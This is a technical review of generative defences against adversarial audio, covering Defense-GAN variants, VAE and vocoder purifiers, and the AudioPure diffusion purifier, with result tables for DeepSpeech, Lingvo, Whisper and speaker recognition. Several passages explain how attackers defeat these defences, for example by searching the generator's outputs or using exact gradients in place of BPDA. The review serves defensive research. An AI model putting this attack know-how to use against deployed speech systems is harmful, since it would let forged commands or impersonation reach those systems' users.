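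chord(a, b) = |a − b| / ( √(1 + a²) · √(1 + b²) )

For eigenvalues of 2 and 3, the distance is 1 / (√5 · √10), or about 0.14. For 20 and 30 it is only 0.017, although the gap is ten times as wide. The formula gives the sine of the angle between two lines with slopes a and b, so for real eigenvalues the distance never exceeds 1, and differences between large values have little effect on it.

The researchers chose chordal distance because an adversarial spectrogram is very close to the original in ordinary distance. They had found in earlier work that chordal distance separates adversarial spectrograms from both clean and noisy ones.

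The search minimises an "adjustment", γ, rather than the chordal distance itself. The researchers add γ to the distance when the plain formula is numerically unreliable, and they had found that γ is large for adversarial spectrograms. The paper gives no formula for γ, so anyone repeating the work would have to get it from the code or the earlier publication.

Spectrograms can have the same eigenvalues but sound different. For example, swapping a spectrogram's time and frequency axes leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, but the result would sound nothing like the original. The researchers therefore also require the ordinary distance between the two spectrograms to be small, though the expression they minimise has no term for it. Their later Sobolev version adds a term for the difference between the spectrograms, because γ can be small even when they differ.

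It is also unclear why a measure that is sensitive to perturbations should help remove them. The defender has no clean spectrogram, so the search minimises the distance to the attacked one. The more sensitive the measure is to the perturbation, the more it penalises outputs that lack it. Any protection must therefore come from the generator's inability to produce the perturbation. The paper does not compare chordal distance with ordinary distance on the same generator, so the contribution of chordal distance is unknown.

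The search took 54 to 67 steps on average in the main tests, compared with 200 steps from each of ten starting points in many of the image experiments. With a partly unstable or over-smoothing generator, it never converged in fewer than 400 steps.

### What the class is

In a class-conditional GAN, the generator receives a label along with z, and the discriminator receives the label too. In a GAN for handwritten digits, the label would be the digit to draw, so z doesn't have to encode the digit and can be used for details such as slant and thickness. The speech generator's z has 128 numbers, and the network learns another 50 to represent the label.

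For speech, the label appears to be the transcript, since Esmaeilpour and colleagues use y for both labels and output phrases and store each training recording with its transcript. But they also report that labels gave a "considerable boost" in computing the probability of each character in each frame, which could mean that the labels are individual characters. The paper does not specify which.

Whole transcripts would make awkward classes because most sentences occur only once in a collection of speech, while each of the ten digits has thousands of examples. A generator trained with one label per sentence would have no label for a new sentence, unless it built labels from words or letters.

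More seriously, the paper does not specify which label the defence used during an attack, which makes the results below hard to interpret. Its diagrams of the search show only z and the spectrogram. If the defence took the label from the recogniser's transcript of the attacked recording, the generator would be conditioned to produce speech that matches the attacker's sentence. If it took the label from the true transcript, the test would give away the answer, because the defence is meant for cases where the correct transcript is unknown. The defence could instead search over labels as well as z, or use a neutral label.

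### Rebuilding the waveform

A spectrogram doesn't record phase, which the defence needs to rebuild a waveform. Esmaeilpour and colleagues combine the generated strengths with the input recording's phase and invert the wavelet transform. They say generating a new phase adds audible hissing and whining.

However, the input's phase comes from the attacked recording, so it may carry part of the perturbation. Suppose that at one frequency the speech has a strength of 10 and the perturbation adds a wave of strength 2, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the speech. The sum has a strength of 10.2, and its phase is shifted by 11 degrees. Even if the generator restores the strength to exactly 10, the rebuilt wave keeps the 11-degree shift, and its difference from the original speech has a strength of 1.97, nearly as large as the original perturbation. If the perturbation had been in step with the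 speech, the sum would have had a strength of 12, and restoring the strength to 10 would have removed the perturbation completely.

A wrong phase may affect a recogniser less than it affects the waveform. DeepSpeech computes its features from frequency strengths and ignores phase, so phase errors affect it only indirectly, where frames overlap and waves reinforce or cancel each other. Rebuilding the same spectrograms with the input's phase and with an estimated phase would show how much these errors affect recognition, but the researchers did not run this experiment.

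### Results against attackers unaware of the defence

Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech with the Carlini–Wagner attack and Taori and colleagues' genetic attack. For these, they used 1,000 Common Voice clips with ten target texts each, and another 500 clips with silence as the target. They attacked Lingvo with Qin and colleagues' robust attack, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings with one target each. They replaced any recording on which an attack failed, so every attack had succeeded before they applied the defence.

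They compared their GAN with MP3-style compression and with an older defence built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it in a single pass, without a search. They measured word error rate (WER) against what the speaker said, and sentence accuracy is the share of recordings transcribed perfectly.

| Attack | Defence | WER | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
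| Carlini–Wagner, DeepSpeech | Autoencoder GAN | 23.98% | 49.17% |
| | Compression | 17.41% | 56.96% |
| | Class-conditional GAN | 5.37% | 78.15% |
| Genetic, DeepSpeech | Autoencoder GAN | 18.54% | 53.76% |
| | Compression | 3.81% | 70.14% |
| | Class-conditional GAN | 3.97% | 68.35% |
| Robust, Lingvo | Autoencoder GAN | 21.23% | 58.90% |
| | Compression | 19.34% | 54.88% |
| | Class-conditional GAN | 7.26% | 67.36% |

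Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the GAN left less than a third as many word errors as compression. Compression did slightly better against the genetic attack, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Doubling the search steps lowered the GAN's word error rate by about 1.09% and raised its sentence accuracy by about 2.58%. If these are percentage points, the longer search would have put the GAN ahead of compression.

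On Lingvo, the robust attack could exceed the usual perturbation limit by more against the GAN (a setting of 400) than against the other two defences (300). A larger perturbation should help the attacker, so the GAN probably faced the harder test, and its advantage may be larger than the table shows.

All of these attacks targeted the undefended recogniser. The researchers also tried backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which the next section covers.

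### The missing test on clean speech

Purification also alters clean recordings, but the paper reports no WER for clean speech, with or without the GAN.

The omission is more serious because the results for repaired speech are better than other measurements for clean speech. A defence can't normally make attacked speech easier to recognise than clean speech. DeepSpeech had a WER of 27.5% on Yang and colleagues' clean Common Voice clips, but 5.37% here after an attack and a repair. Lingvo got 58.6% of Qin and colleagues' clean sentences entirely right, but 67.36% of the attacked and rebuilt sentences here.

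The versions of the recognisers and the choice of recordings may explain part of this. Another clue is the researchers' remark that, for consistency, "we set the SLA to 100% for all defense algorithms", where SLA is sentence accuracy. This may mean that they kept only recordings that the recogniser transcribed perfectly before the attack, or that they used its transcript of the clean audio as the reference. In either case, the table would show how much of the recogniser's original performance the defence restored, and would leave out recordings that were already difficult.

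Joshi and colleagues provide some independent evidence of the cost. When Joshi and colleagues adapted Defense-GAN to software that identifies speakers, the generated spectrograms were too smooth, and accuracy on clean speech fell. They mixed part of the input back in:

x** = α · x* + (1 − α) · x

where x is the input spectrogram, x* is the generated one and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.7, the result contains 30% of the input, and with it 30% of the change that the attack made to the spectrogram. The defender has to trade accuracy on clean speech against protection.

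### Training that collapses

The class-conditional GAN collapsed after about 9,300 training iterations on Common Voice and 6,800 on LibriSpeech. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the generator can amplify its input, but this over-smoothed the spectrograms. They then replaced the long recordings in the training set with shorter ones. This delayed the collapse to about 10,000 iterations, and they used the generator saved just before it.

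A collapsed generator makes a poor defence because the search can only return sounds that the generator can produce. If the generator has lost some of the variety of speech, its closest imitation of a sentence may contain different words. Training on short recordings also limits the defence. The same researchers later wrote that it might fail on recordings longer than six seconds. Most voice commands fit within that limit, but dictation and phone calls usually do not.

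### The cyclic successor

In *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) tried to make training more stable by using two generators, two discriminators and no class labels. Leaving out the labels also removes the problem of choosing one during an attack.

The search now has two stages. The defence first finds a candidate z₁ whose spectrogram G₁(z₁) resembles the input. It then refines the candidate by reducing the difference between the outputs of the two generators:

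minimise ‖G₁(z₁) − G₂(z₂)‖²

The final spectrogram comes from G₁. The second generator is simpler and constrains the first. If G₁ reproduces a detail of the perturbation, that detail should be harder for both networks to produce, so the second stage may help to remove it. However, this stage no longer uses the input, so it could also remove real detail from the speech.

On Carlini–Wagner examples, WER was 8.19% with the cyclic GAN and 16.75% with the class-conditional one. The cyclic GAN also did better against four of the other five attacks. The exception was the loudspeaker attack Metamorph, where WER was 17.42% with the cyclic GAN and 10.26% with the class-conditional one. The paper does not explain this result.

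The cyclic GAN was only slightly more stable than the class-conditional one. In the Carlini–Wagner tests, it lasted 29,100 iterations before complete collapse, compared with 26,700 for the class-conditional GAN. The original paper reported 9,300 for the class-conditional GAN, about a third as many, so the two papers must have trained the network differently or defined collapse differently. The researchers concede that the cyclic GAN slightly over-smooths the spectrogram and may not produce noise-free speech.

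### The Sobolev successor

*Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) replaces the wavelet transform with a short-time Fourier transform and uses five discriminators, whose filters cover increasingly wide ranges of the spectrum. Using several discriminators gives the generator more informative gradients.

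They also changed how training measures the gap between real and generated speech. Instead of a probability, a function f called a critic gives each spectrogram a score. Training looks for the critic that best separates the average scores of the two groups:

max_f E[f(G(z))] − E[f(x)], subject to E‖∇f‖² ≤ 1

Without the condition, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying every score by an ever larger number. The condition limits how steeply, on average, the scores can change as the spectrogram changes. Functions limited in this way belong to a Sobolev space, which is defined by the size of a function's gradients. The researchers chose this space because it is closely connected with Fourier coefficients, which the spectrogram contains.

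Finally, this version discards the input's phase and estimates a new one with the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which repeatedly converts between waveform and spectrogram until the phase fits the strengths. The input's phase can therefore no longer carry the perturbation into the rebuilt audio. The researchers instead justify the change by saying that the original phase may not always be available.

The best Sobolev version had a WER of 4.21% and a sentence accuracy of 79.24% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 14.52% and 61.23% for the class-conditional GAN, which did far worse than the results in its own paper. The Sobolev version had the lowest WER against all six attacks in the test. Its generator started to lose variety after 31,000 iterations, compared with about 26,000 when the researchers trained the same network with two other common measures.

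Esmaeilpour and colleagues acknowledge that the search may never converge on long recordings with a lot of background noise. They add that when several people are speaking, the generator may not learn enough variety and may even reproduce the adversarial perturbation in the rebuilt audio.

### How much the successors gained

The published results depend heavily on the test. The table gives the WER on DeepSpeech from four papers by overlapping groups of researchers. The last row, from *RSD-GAN* (Esmaeilpour, Chaalia and Cardinal, 2022), averages over a wide range of attacks, while the other rows are for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

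| Paper | Compression | Class-conditional GAN | Cyclic GAN | Sobolev GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, 2020 | 17.41% | 5.37% | – | – |
| Cyclic, 2021 | – | 16.75% | 8.19% | – |
| Sobolev, 2021 | 19.14% | 14.52% | – | 4.21% |
| *RSD-GAN*, 2022 | 29.01% | 9.33% | 8.91% | 8.22% |

Within a year of the first paper, the class-conditional GAN's WER had roughly tripled, while compression's had hardly changed. The attack was nominally the same, so the difference in recordings most likely caused the increase. The Sobolev paper's collections included clips longer than six seconds, which the class-conditional GAN handles badly. If clip length explains the increase, the original WER of 5.37% applies mainly to short clips.

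In the 2022 comparison, which tested all three GANs, the Sobolev version's advantage over the class-conditional one shrank to about one percentage point on DeepSpeech and Kaldi and three on Lingvo. All three GANs still made less than a third as many errors as compression on DeepSpeech. At least against an attacker who ignores the defence, the evidence that rebuilding speech works better than compressing it is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one GAN design.

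Esmaeilpour and colleagues say they designed RSD-GAN because the Sobolev version harms speech quality. Their measurements show slightly better quality for the Sobolev version than for the cyclic and class-conditional GANs, so the harm must be relative to the unprocessed recording. RSD-GAN adds simulated room echo to the critic's training and limits the critic more tightly. On DeepSpeech, it improved a standard signal-to-noise score from 26.3 to 34.1 and lowered WER from 8.22% to 6.11%. On Kaldi and Lingvo, its WER was slightly higher than the Sobolev version's.

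## Do generative defences survive attacks aimed at them?

Most generative defences lose much of their protection once the attacker can compute gradients through them. The best published results are for a diffusion model that protects a spoken-digit classifier, and they come from its designers' own tests. The class-conditional GAN has had only a brief test, also by its designers, who found the attack effective.

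A generative defence replaces a recording with a similar one that its model can produce. An attacker can therefore look for a perturbation that the model will reproduce, or exploit the errors the defence makes when it rebuilds the recording. Researchers have tried both approaches on the original Defense-GAN.

### The attack on the image version

Defense-GAN was the one image defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They attacked it on handwritten digits because its designers did not claim it could protect more varied images.

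Defense-GAN's search typically takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each starting point. Every step is smooth, so an attacker could in principle compute the gradient through the whole search. However, the search behaves like an extremely deep network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradients of all its steps together, and the result can become too small or too large for an optimiser to use. Over 200 steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% at each step leaves less than a billionth of it, while enlarging it by 10% at each step multiplies it by almost 200 million.

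Athalye and colleagues get round this by leaving out the search. They look directly for a generator input z such that

G(z) ≈ x, but c(G(z)) ≠ c(x)

where G is the generator, x the clean image and c the classifier's answer. The gradient only has to pass through the generator and the classifier, both of which are ordinary networks. They found such images, so the generator could produce pictures that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, and the defence would fail every time.

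The real search is imperfect and returns a picture slightly different from the one it received, which was enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues therefore built another attack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55%, compared with 92% to 99% in the designers' own white-box tests on digits.

The remaining 55% is not very reassuring, because part of it comes from the search's inaccuracy. Improving the generator or the search would reproduce clean images more accurately, but it would also preserve more of the adversarial images that the generator can produce.

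A similar defence, PixelDefend, did worse. It uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on small colour photographs and thought that attacking the whole defence end to end would be impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% with BPDA. BPDA's approximation works well here because PixelDefend can change each pixel only slightly, so its output stays close to its input.

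The two defences that roughly matched their claimed accuracy under attack both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on the same photographs when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other kept only 15% accuracy at half that limit, but its designers had claimed little more.

### How the class-conditional GAN's designers tested it

Esmaeilpour and colleagues write that BPDA easily disrupts the original Defense-GAN, and they present their class-conditional version partly as a response. They found that BPDA was effective against their own defence too. To get back to almost the same word error rate (WER) and sentence accuracy as before, the search needed 2.37 times as many steps for DeepSpeech (roughly 130 to 160) and 3.12 times as many for Lingvo (roughly 180).

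This is a weak test, and the paper describes it in only a few sentences. It does not report the WER under BPDA at the original number of steps, so readers cannot tell whether the attack caused a few extra errors or ruined the transcripts. It also omits the size of the perturbation, the number of attack steps and the function that replaced the search in the backward pass. The researchers say they investigated "the same crafted adversarial examples". If this means they reused recordings made to fool the undefended recogniser, the attack was not adaptive.

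The recovery is also less encouraging than it looks, because the paper does not describe a new attack on the longer search. Adding steps to the search changes the defence, and an informed attacker would attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues give a general rule for evaluations that if the defender modifies the defence after a test, the next attack has to take the modification into account.

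If the generator can reproduce a perturbation, a longer search should not remove it, because searching longer only brings the generated copy closer to the attacked recording. More steps restored the scores, so the attack probably relied on the search stopping too early. The more threatening attack on speech would look for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, as Athalye and colleagues did with digits. The attacker would choose z, turn the generated spectrogram back into sound, and lower the CTC loss on the target text while keeping the sound close to the original. Gradients can pass through the generator, the inverse wavelet transform and the recogniser, so the attacker would not need BPDA to find candidates. The paper reports no attack of this kind.

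### Four defences for speaker recognition

Joshi and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of generative defences for audio. They studied speaker identification and used only adaptive attacks to evaluate their best defences. The system had to identify which of 40 people was speaking in each of 1,283 LibriSpeech recordings, and it was right every time when there was no attack or defence. They chose untargeted attacks because these succeed more easily and should therefore be harder to defend against.

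They compared four ways of processing the audio before identification:

- **Defense-GAN** rebuilds the spectrogram 80 frames at a time. In these tests, the researchers used an equal mixture of the generated and original spectrograms. With 75% generated, accuracy on clean speech fell to 72%, and with 25% the defence brought no benefit.
- **A variational autoencoder (VAE)** compresses the spectrogram into a short random code and rebuilds it from the code in one pass.
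- **A vocoder** turns a spectrogram back into sound. The researchers used Parallel WaveGAN, a network trained as a GAN, which receives the recording's mel spectrogram and random noise and produces a new waveform in one pass.
- **Randomised smoothing** adds random noise to the recording. The researchers also trained the speaker model on noisy speech so that it could cope.

The VAE is trained to maximise

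E[log P(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ P(z))

where q(z | x) is the distribution of codes z that the encoder gives for the spectrogram x, and P(z) is a fixed distribution of random codes. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the fixed one. If the two were identical, the code would contain no information about the speech. Subtracting this term therefore limits how much information gets through, and the researchers hoped that small perturbations would be among the details lost. They also trained the VAE to rebuild clean spectrograms from noisy ones.

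The VAE initially lowered accuracy on clean speech to about 91%. After the researchers fine-tuned the speaker model on the VAE's output, accuracy rose to about 99%. The vocoder lowered accuracy so little that the speaker model did not need fine-tuning.

The table gives accuracy under the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack for classifiers. The numbers at the top give the largest change the iterative attack could make to any sample, converted to the 16-bit scale. "Exact" means the attacker computed gradients through the defence.

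| Defence | Attacker's gradient | Clean | 3 | 33 | 330 | 3,300 | 6,600 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 100% | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Smoothing | Not specified | 98.0% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 2.0% | 96.9% |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 96.3% | 85.0% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
| VAE | BPDA | 98.9% | 94.7% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 56.1% |
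| VAE | Exact | 99.4% | 92.3% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0% | 94.7% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Smoothing, then VAE | BPDA | 95.2% | 96.6% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 63.1% | 9.8% | 95.5% |
| Smoothing, then VAE | Exact | 95.2% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 19.1% | 2.7% | 95.8% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | BPDA | 95.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
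| Smoothing, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 3.1% | 92.8% |

Defense-GAN gave useful protection only against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Across the twelve attacks in the study, the system's accuracy averaged about 50% with Defense-GAN, slightly lower than without it. The defence lowered accuracy under several one-step attacks that the undefended system mostly withstood.

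Half of the final spectrogram came straight from the attacked recording, so this is not quite a test of Defense-GAN on its own. That half also gave the attacker a gradient path that bypassed the search.

### Why approximate gradients made the vocoder look strong

The paper's main result is that smoothing followed by the vocoder averaged 93% accuracy against BPDA, compared with 52% without a defence. When the attacker used exact gradients, the combination averaged about 76%. Smoothing alone also averaged about 76%, so the vocoder added almost nothing against the stronger attacker. Against the iterative attack with a limit of 330, adding the vocoder to smoothing lowered accuracy.

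Both averages also include attacks that barely affect the undefended system, which was right more than 90% of the time under most of the one-step attacks and every time under a universal perturbation computed on a different model. The results for the iterative and Carlini–Wagner attacks are therefore more informative than the averages.

The difference between BPDA and exact gradients is largest for the vocoder used alone. With a perturbation limit of 330, its accuracy was 99.5% against BPDA and 0.8% against exact gradients. The two attacks differed only in the direction in which they changed the samples.

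Joshi and colleagues do not specify how they approximated the vocoder, but for Defense-GAN they treated the defence as leaving its input unchanged. If they did the same here, the attack was bound to be weak. A vocoder receives no information about phase, so its output can sound the same as the input while differing at almost every sample. For example, shifting a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond, or half a cycle, turns every peak into a trough. If the gradient at the speaker model then shows that a certain sample should be raised, raising that sample in the original recording changes the tone in the wrong direction. Hussain and colleagues had met the same problem with WaveGuard's mel inversion.

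The VAE results fit this explanation. The VAE rebuilds the spectrogram, and its output lines up with its input frame by frame, so treating it as the identity function gives a more useful gradient than doing the same for the vocoder. With a limit of 33, changing from BPDA to exact gradients lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 35.3% for the VAE and from 99.7% to 36.4% for the vocoder, so the two defences are about equally weak under exact gradients.

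The researchers also ran longer attacks, with 50 or 100 steps, and found that the vocoder still improved accuracy by more than 97 percentage points on average. These results resemble the BPDA scores, not the scores under exact gradients. More steps do not help an attacker whose gradient points in the wrong direction, so this improvement is not evidence of a stronger defence.

An attacker can compute exact gradients for the VAE and the vocoder because each is a single pass through a network. Joshi and colleagues describe Defense-GAN's search as non-differentiable and tested the defence only with BPDA. An attacker could differentiate through the search, but the gradients would probably be useless for the reasons Athalye and colleagues give. Defense-GAN was therefore tested against a weaker attack than the other two and still came last. It could do even worse against an attack that searches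 among its generator's outputs.

BPDA is a reasonable model of an attacker who has the speaker model's weights but not the defence's. Even that attacker might do much better than these results suggest, because a vocoder trained on other speech performs nearly the same function as the defence's. The attacker could use a public vocoder for the backward pass instead of the identity function. Joshi and colleagues had two vocoders, one of them public, but do not report using one to attack the other.

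### How much the added noise costs

Smoothing accounts for most of the protection that remained under exact gradients, but it needs loud noise. To resist the iterative attack, the noise's standard deviation had to be about ten times the largest change the attacker could make. The version in the table used a standard deviation of about 6,600 on the 16-bit scale, which the researchers call very perceptible. Only the speaker model receives this noise, and it could usually still identify the right voice out of 40.

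Performance suffered much more in speaker verification, where the system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Joshi and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. They used exact gradients and half as much noise as in the table above.

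| Defence | Clean | Iterative, limit 3 | Iterative, limit 33 | Iterative, limit 330 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 48.89% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Vocoder | 3.08% | 23.98% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 41.97% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | 21.29% | 22.28% | 27.89% | 49.48% | 21.23% |

Smoothing raised the error rate on clean audio almost tenfold, to a level few people would accept in a system that checks identity. It might also harm speech recognition in a similar way, since a recogniser has to distinguish thousands of words, many of which sound alike. Joshi and colleagues left tests on speech recognition for future work.

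The results for smoothing may also be too favourable. Smoothing is randomised, so the attacker should use expectation over transformation (EOT), but the paper does not mention using it.

### Purifying speech with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that generates data by removing noise. During training, the developer adds known amounts of random noise to clean recordings, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new recording, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

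Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, use only the last few of these steps. Their defence, AudioPure, adds noise to the incoming recording and then uses the model to remove it. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the model, trained only on clean speech, should restore the speech without the perturbation.

The noising stage computes

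x_n = √ᾱ_n · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_n) · ε

where x + δ is the attacked recording, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, n is the number of noising steps, and ᾱ_n is a number that starts close to 1 and falls as n rises. Suppose ᾱ_n is 0.9996. The recording keeps 99.98% of its amplitude, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where the samples run from −1 to 1. In the main tests, the attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the noise would be about ten times as large as the perturbation.

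The model then removes the noise step by step:

x_{n−1} = (1/√α_n) · ( x_n − (β_n / √(1 − ᾱ_n)) · ε_θ(x_n, n) ) + σ_n · ε′

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, β_n sets how much noise step n adds, and α_n is 1 − β_n. The last term adds a small amount of fresh noise, ε′, with standard deviation σ_n. AudioPure relies on DiffWave, a public diffusion model with 200 steps, and normally uses three of them in each direction. The classifier then receives the cleaned recording, and neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs retraining.

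Defense-GAN searches for an output that matches the attacked recording, whereas AudioPure needs only a few passes through a network, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient. Wu and colleagues did this with the adjoint method, which recalculates intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them all in memory. Using the exact gradient avoids the weakness in the vocoder's BPDA tests.

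The researchers tested AudioPure on one-second recordings of the digits from zero to nine. They attacked it using projected gradient descent under one of two limits. The first caps the change to each sample at 0.002, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale. The second caps the square root of the summed squared changes at 0.253, the value produced by changing all 16,000 samples by 0.002. The second limit lets the attacker concentrate the same total energy in the parts of the recording that matter most. The researchers also tried FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries.

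| Defence | Clean | 10 steps, limit per sample | 100 steps, limit per sample | 100 steps, limit on total | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |

AudioPure did better than adversarial training against both white-box attacks, but worse against FAKEBOB. Its accuracy stopped falling after about 70 attack steps. Averaging the gradient over more draws of the random noise made little difference, so the randomness does not seem to have limited the attack. With four other classifiers, accuracy under a 70-step attack was between 70% and 85%.

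The last row of the table is for a diffusion model that cleans the mel spectrogram instead of the waveform. It did better than AudioPure after ten attack steps but much worse after 100, so a test that stopped at ten would have favoured the weaker design. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram version is weaker because a spectrogram holds less information than the waveform.

### Choosing the number of diffusion steps

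The number of steps has to suit the size of the perturbation, which the defender does not know in advance. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the speech. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy for several combinations:

| Largest change per sample | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
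| 0.004 | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

An attacker who knows that the defender uses three steps can reduce accuracy to 53% by raising the perturbation limit to 0.016. For a recording that peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale, the perturbation's relative loudness would be about −26 dB, louder than the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation but much quieter than the −15 dB needed to break WaveGuard's mel inversion. The two tasks differ, however, since making a digit classifier fail is easier than making a recogniser return an exact sentence.

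All the figures in this table come from ten-step attacks, but in the researchers' other results the attack keeps improving until about 70 steps. True accuracy is probably lower, particularly for larger perturbations. In the column for ten diffusion steps, accuracy hardly changes when the perturbation limit rises eightfold, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues treat as a warning sign that an attack is not working properly. Alternatively, ten diffusion steps may damage the speech so much that most of the errors have nothing to do with the attack.

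### A guarantee for small perturbations

Wu and colleagues also report results that do not depend on how strong any attack is. They make 100,000 copies of a recording, add random noise to each, clean and classify them, and count the answers. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Size is the square root of the sum of the perturbation's squared values, as in the attacks with a limit on the total.

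With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the system gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 40% of recordings at a perturbation size of 0.25, and for 21% at a size of 1. A classifier trained on noisy speech, without a diffusion model, reached 39% and 14%, so the diffusion model helps mainly against larger perturbations.

The 40% is far below the 84% that AudioPure achieved under attack at almost the same size, but the guarantee applies to a different set-up with far more noise. The gap therefore does not mean that a better attack would bring the 84% down to 40%. With that much noise, the system classified only 45% of recordings correctly even when no guarantee against a perturbation was required. The evidence for the ordinary three-step version is still that it withstood the attacks its designers tried.

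### From spoken digits to sentences

Speech recognition tolerates less damage to the audio than classifying ten digits does, because a recogniser has to get every word of a sentence right. Kühne, Kitchen and Jensen (2024) applied diffusion models to sentences from Common Voice in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*. They report that two noising steps were enough to defend completely against targeted white-box attacks. They also used a pretrained diffusion model to detect attacks with high accuracy, without additional training.

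A "white-box" attack can assume access to the recogniser alone or to both the recogniser and the defence. Carlini–Wagner examples break under faint noise, so two noising steps should defeat them even if the diffusion model contributes little. An attacker who also targeted the defence would compute gradients through two denoising steps, which is easier than through AudioPure's three, and use EOT to handle the random noise.

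Nafez and colleagues later tested this purifier, with the settings Kühne and colleagues recommend, on Whisper-medium fine-tuned for Polish and Portuguese. They computed an untargeted attack on the public version of Whisper, without taking the purifier into account. They compared the purifier with an ordinary speech denoiser (CleanUNet) and two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, including their own method, TransferBreaker. The table gives the WER.

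| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The purifier's WER on clean speech was roughly double CleanUNet's, and more than half the words were still wrong under attack. An attacker who designed the perturbation to pass through the purifier would probably do at least as well.

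These results are consistent with the claim that two steps stop targeted attacks, because the purifier could prevent every forged command and still leave half the words in a transcript wrong.

Nafez and colleagues were comparing the purifier with their own defence, and placed the purifier in front of a recogniser that had been fine-tuned separately. Some of the harm to clean speech may be avoidable. Joshi and colleagues recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the VAE by fine-tuning their speaker model on its output. Fine-tuning Whisper on purified speech might have a similar effect, but the defence would then require changing the recogniser.

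## Do the defences work for systems that produce no transcript?

Defences that alter the audio can also protect systems that produce no transcript, but checks that compare transcripts need something else to compare. Researchers have found substitutes for transcripts in some of these systems, though they have rarely tested these substitutes against an attacker who knows about the defence.

The temporal-dependency check compares the beginnings of two transcripts, so it can't be applied directly to a sound classifier, which gives a whole clip one label, such as "dog bark". A defender could instead check whether the first half of the clip gets the same label as the whole, but the labels could differ even on an unaltered clip if the dog barks only in the second half. Similarly, Yang and colleagues left one-second spoken commands out of their test because such short clips have little temporal dependency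 to check.

A speaker verifier returns a score for how closely a voice matches that of the person the speaker claims to be. Scores are easier to work with than labels because a defender can measure small changes in a score.

An audio language model takes in speech or other sound and answers in free text. It usually generates answers with some randomness, so it may word two answers to the same clean recording quite differently. A high character error rate between them therefore doesn't indicate an attack.

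Purification avoids the problem because it doesn't compare outputs. Quantisation has protected a classifier of spoken commands, and AudioPure a classifier of spoken digits.

### Making a sound classifier harder to fool

Many sound classifiers process spectrograms with networks designed for images. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the deep network with a support vector machine (SVM). They reasoned that a perturbation has less effect on a classifier that learns from a short list of features than on one that learns from raw data.

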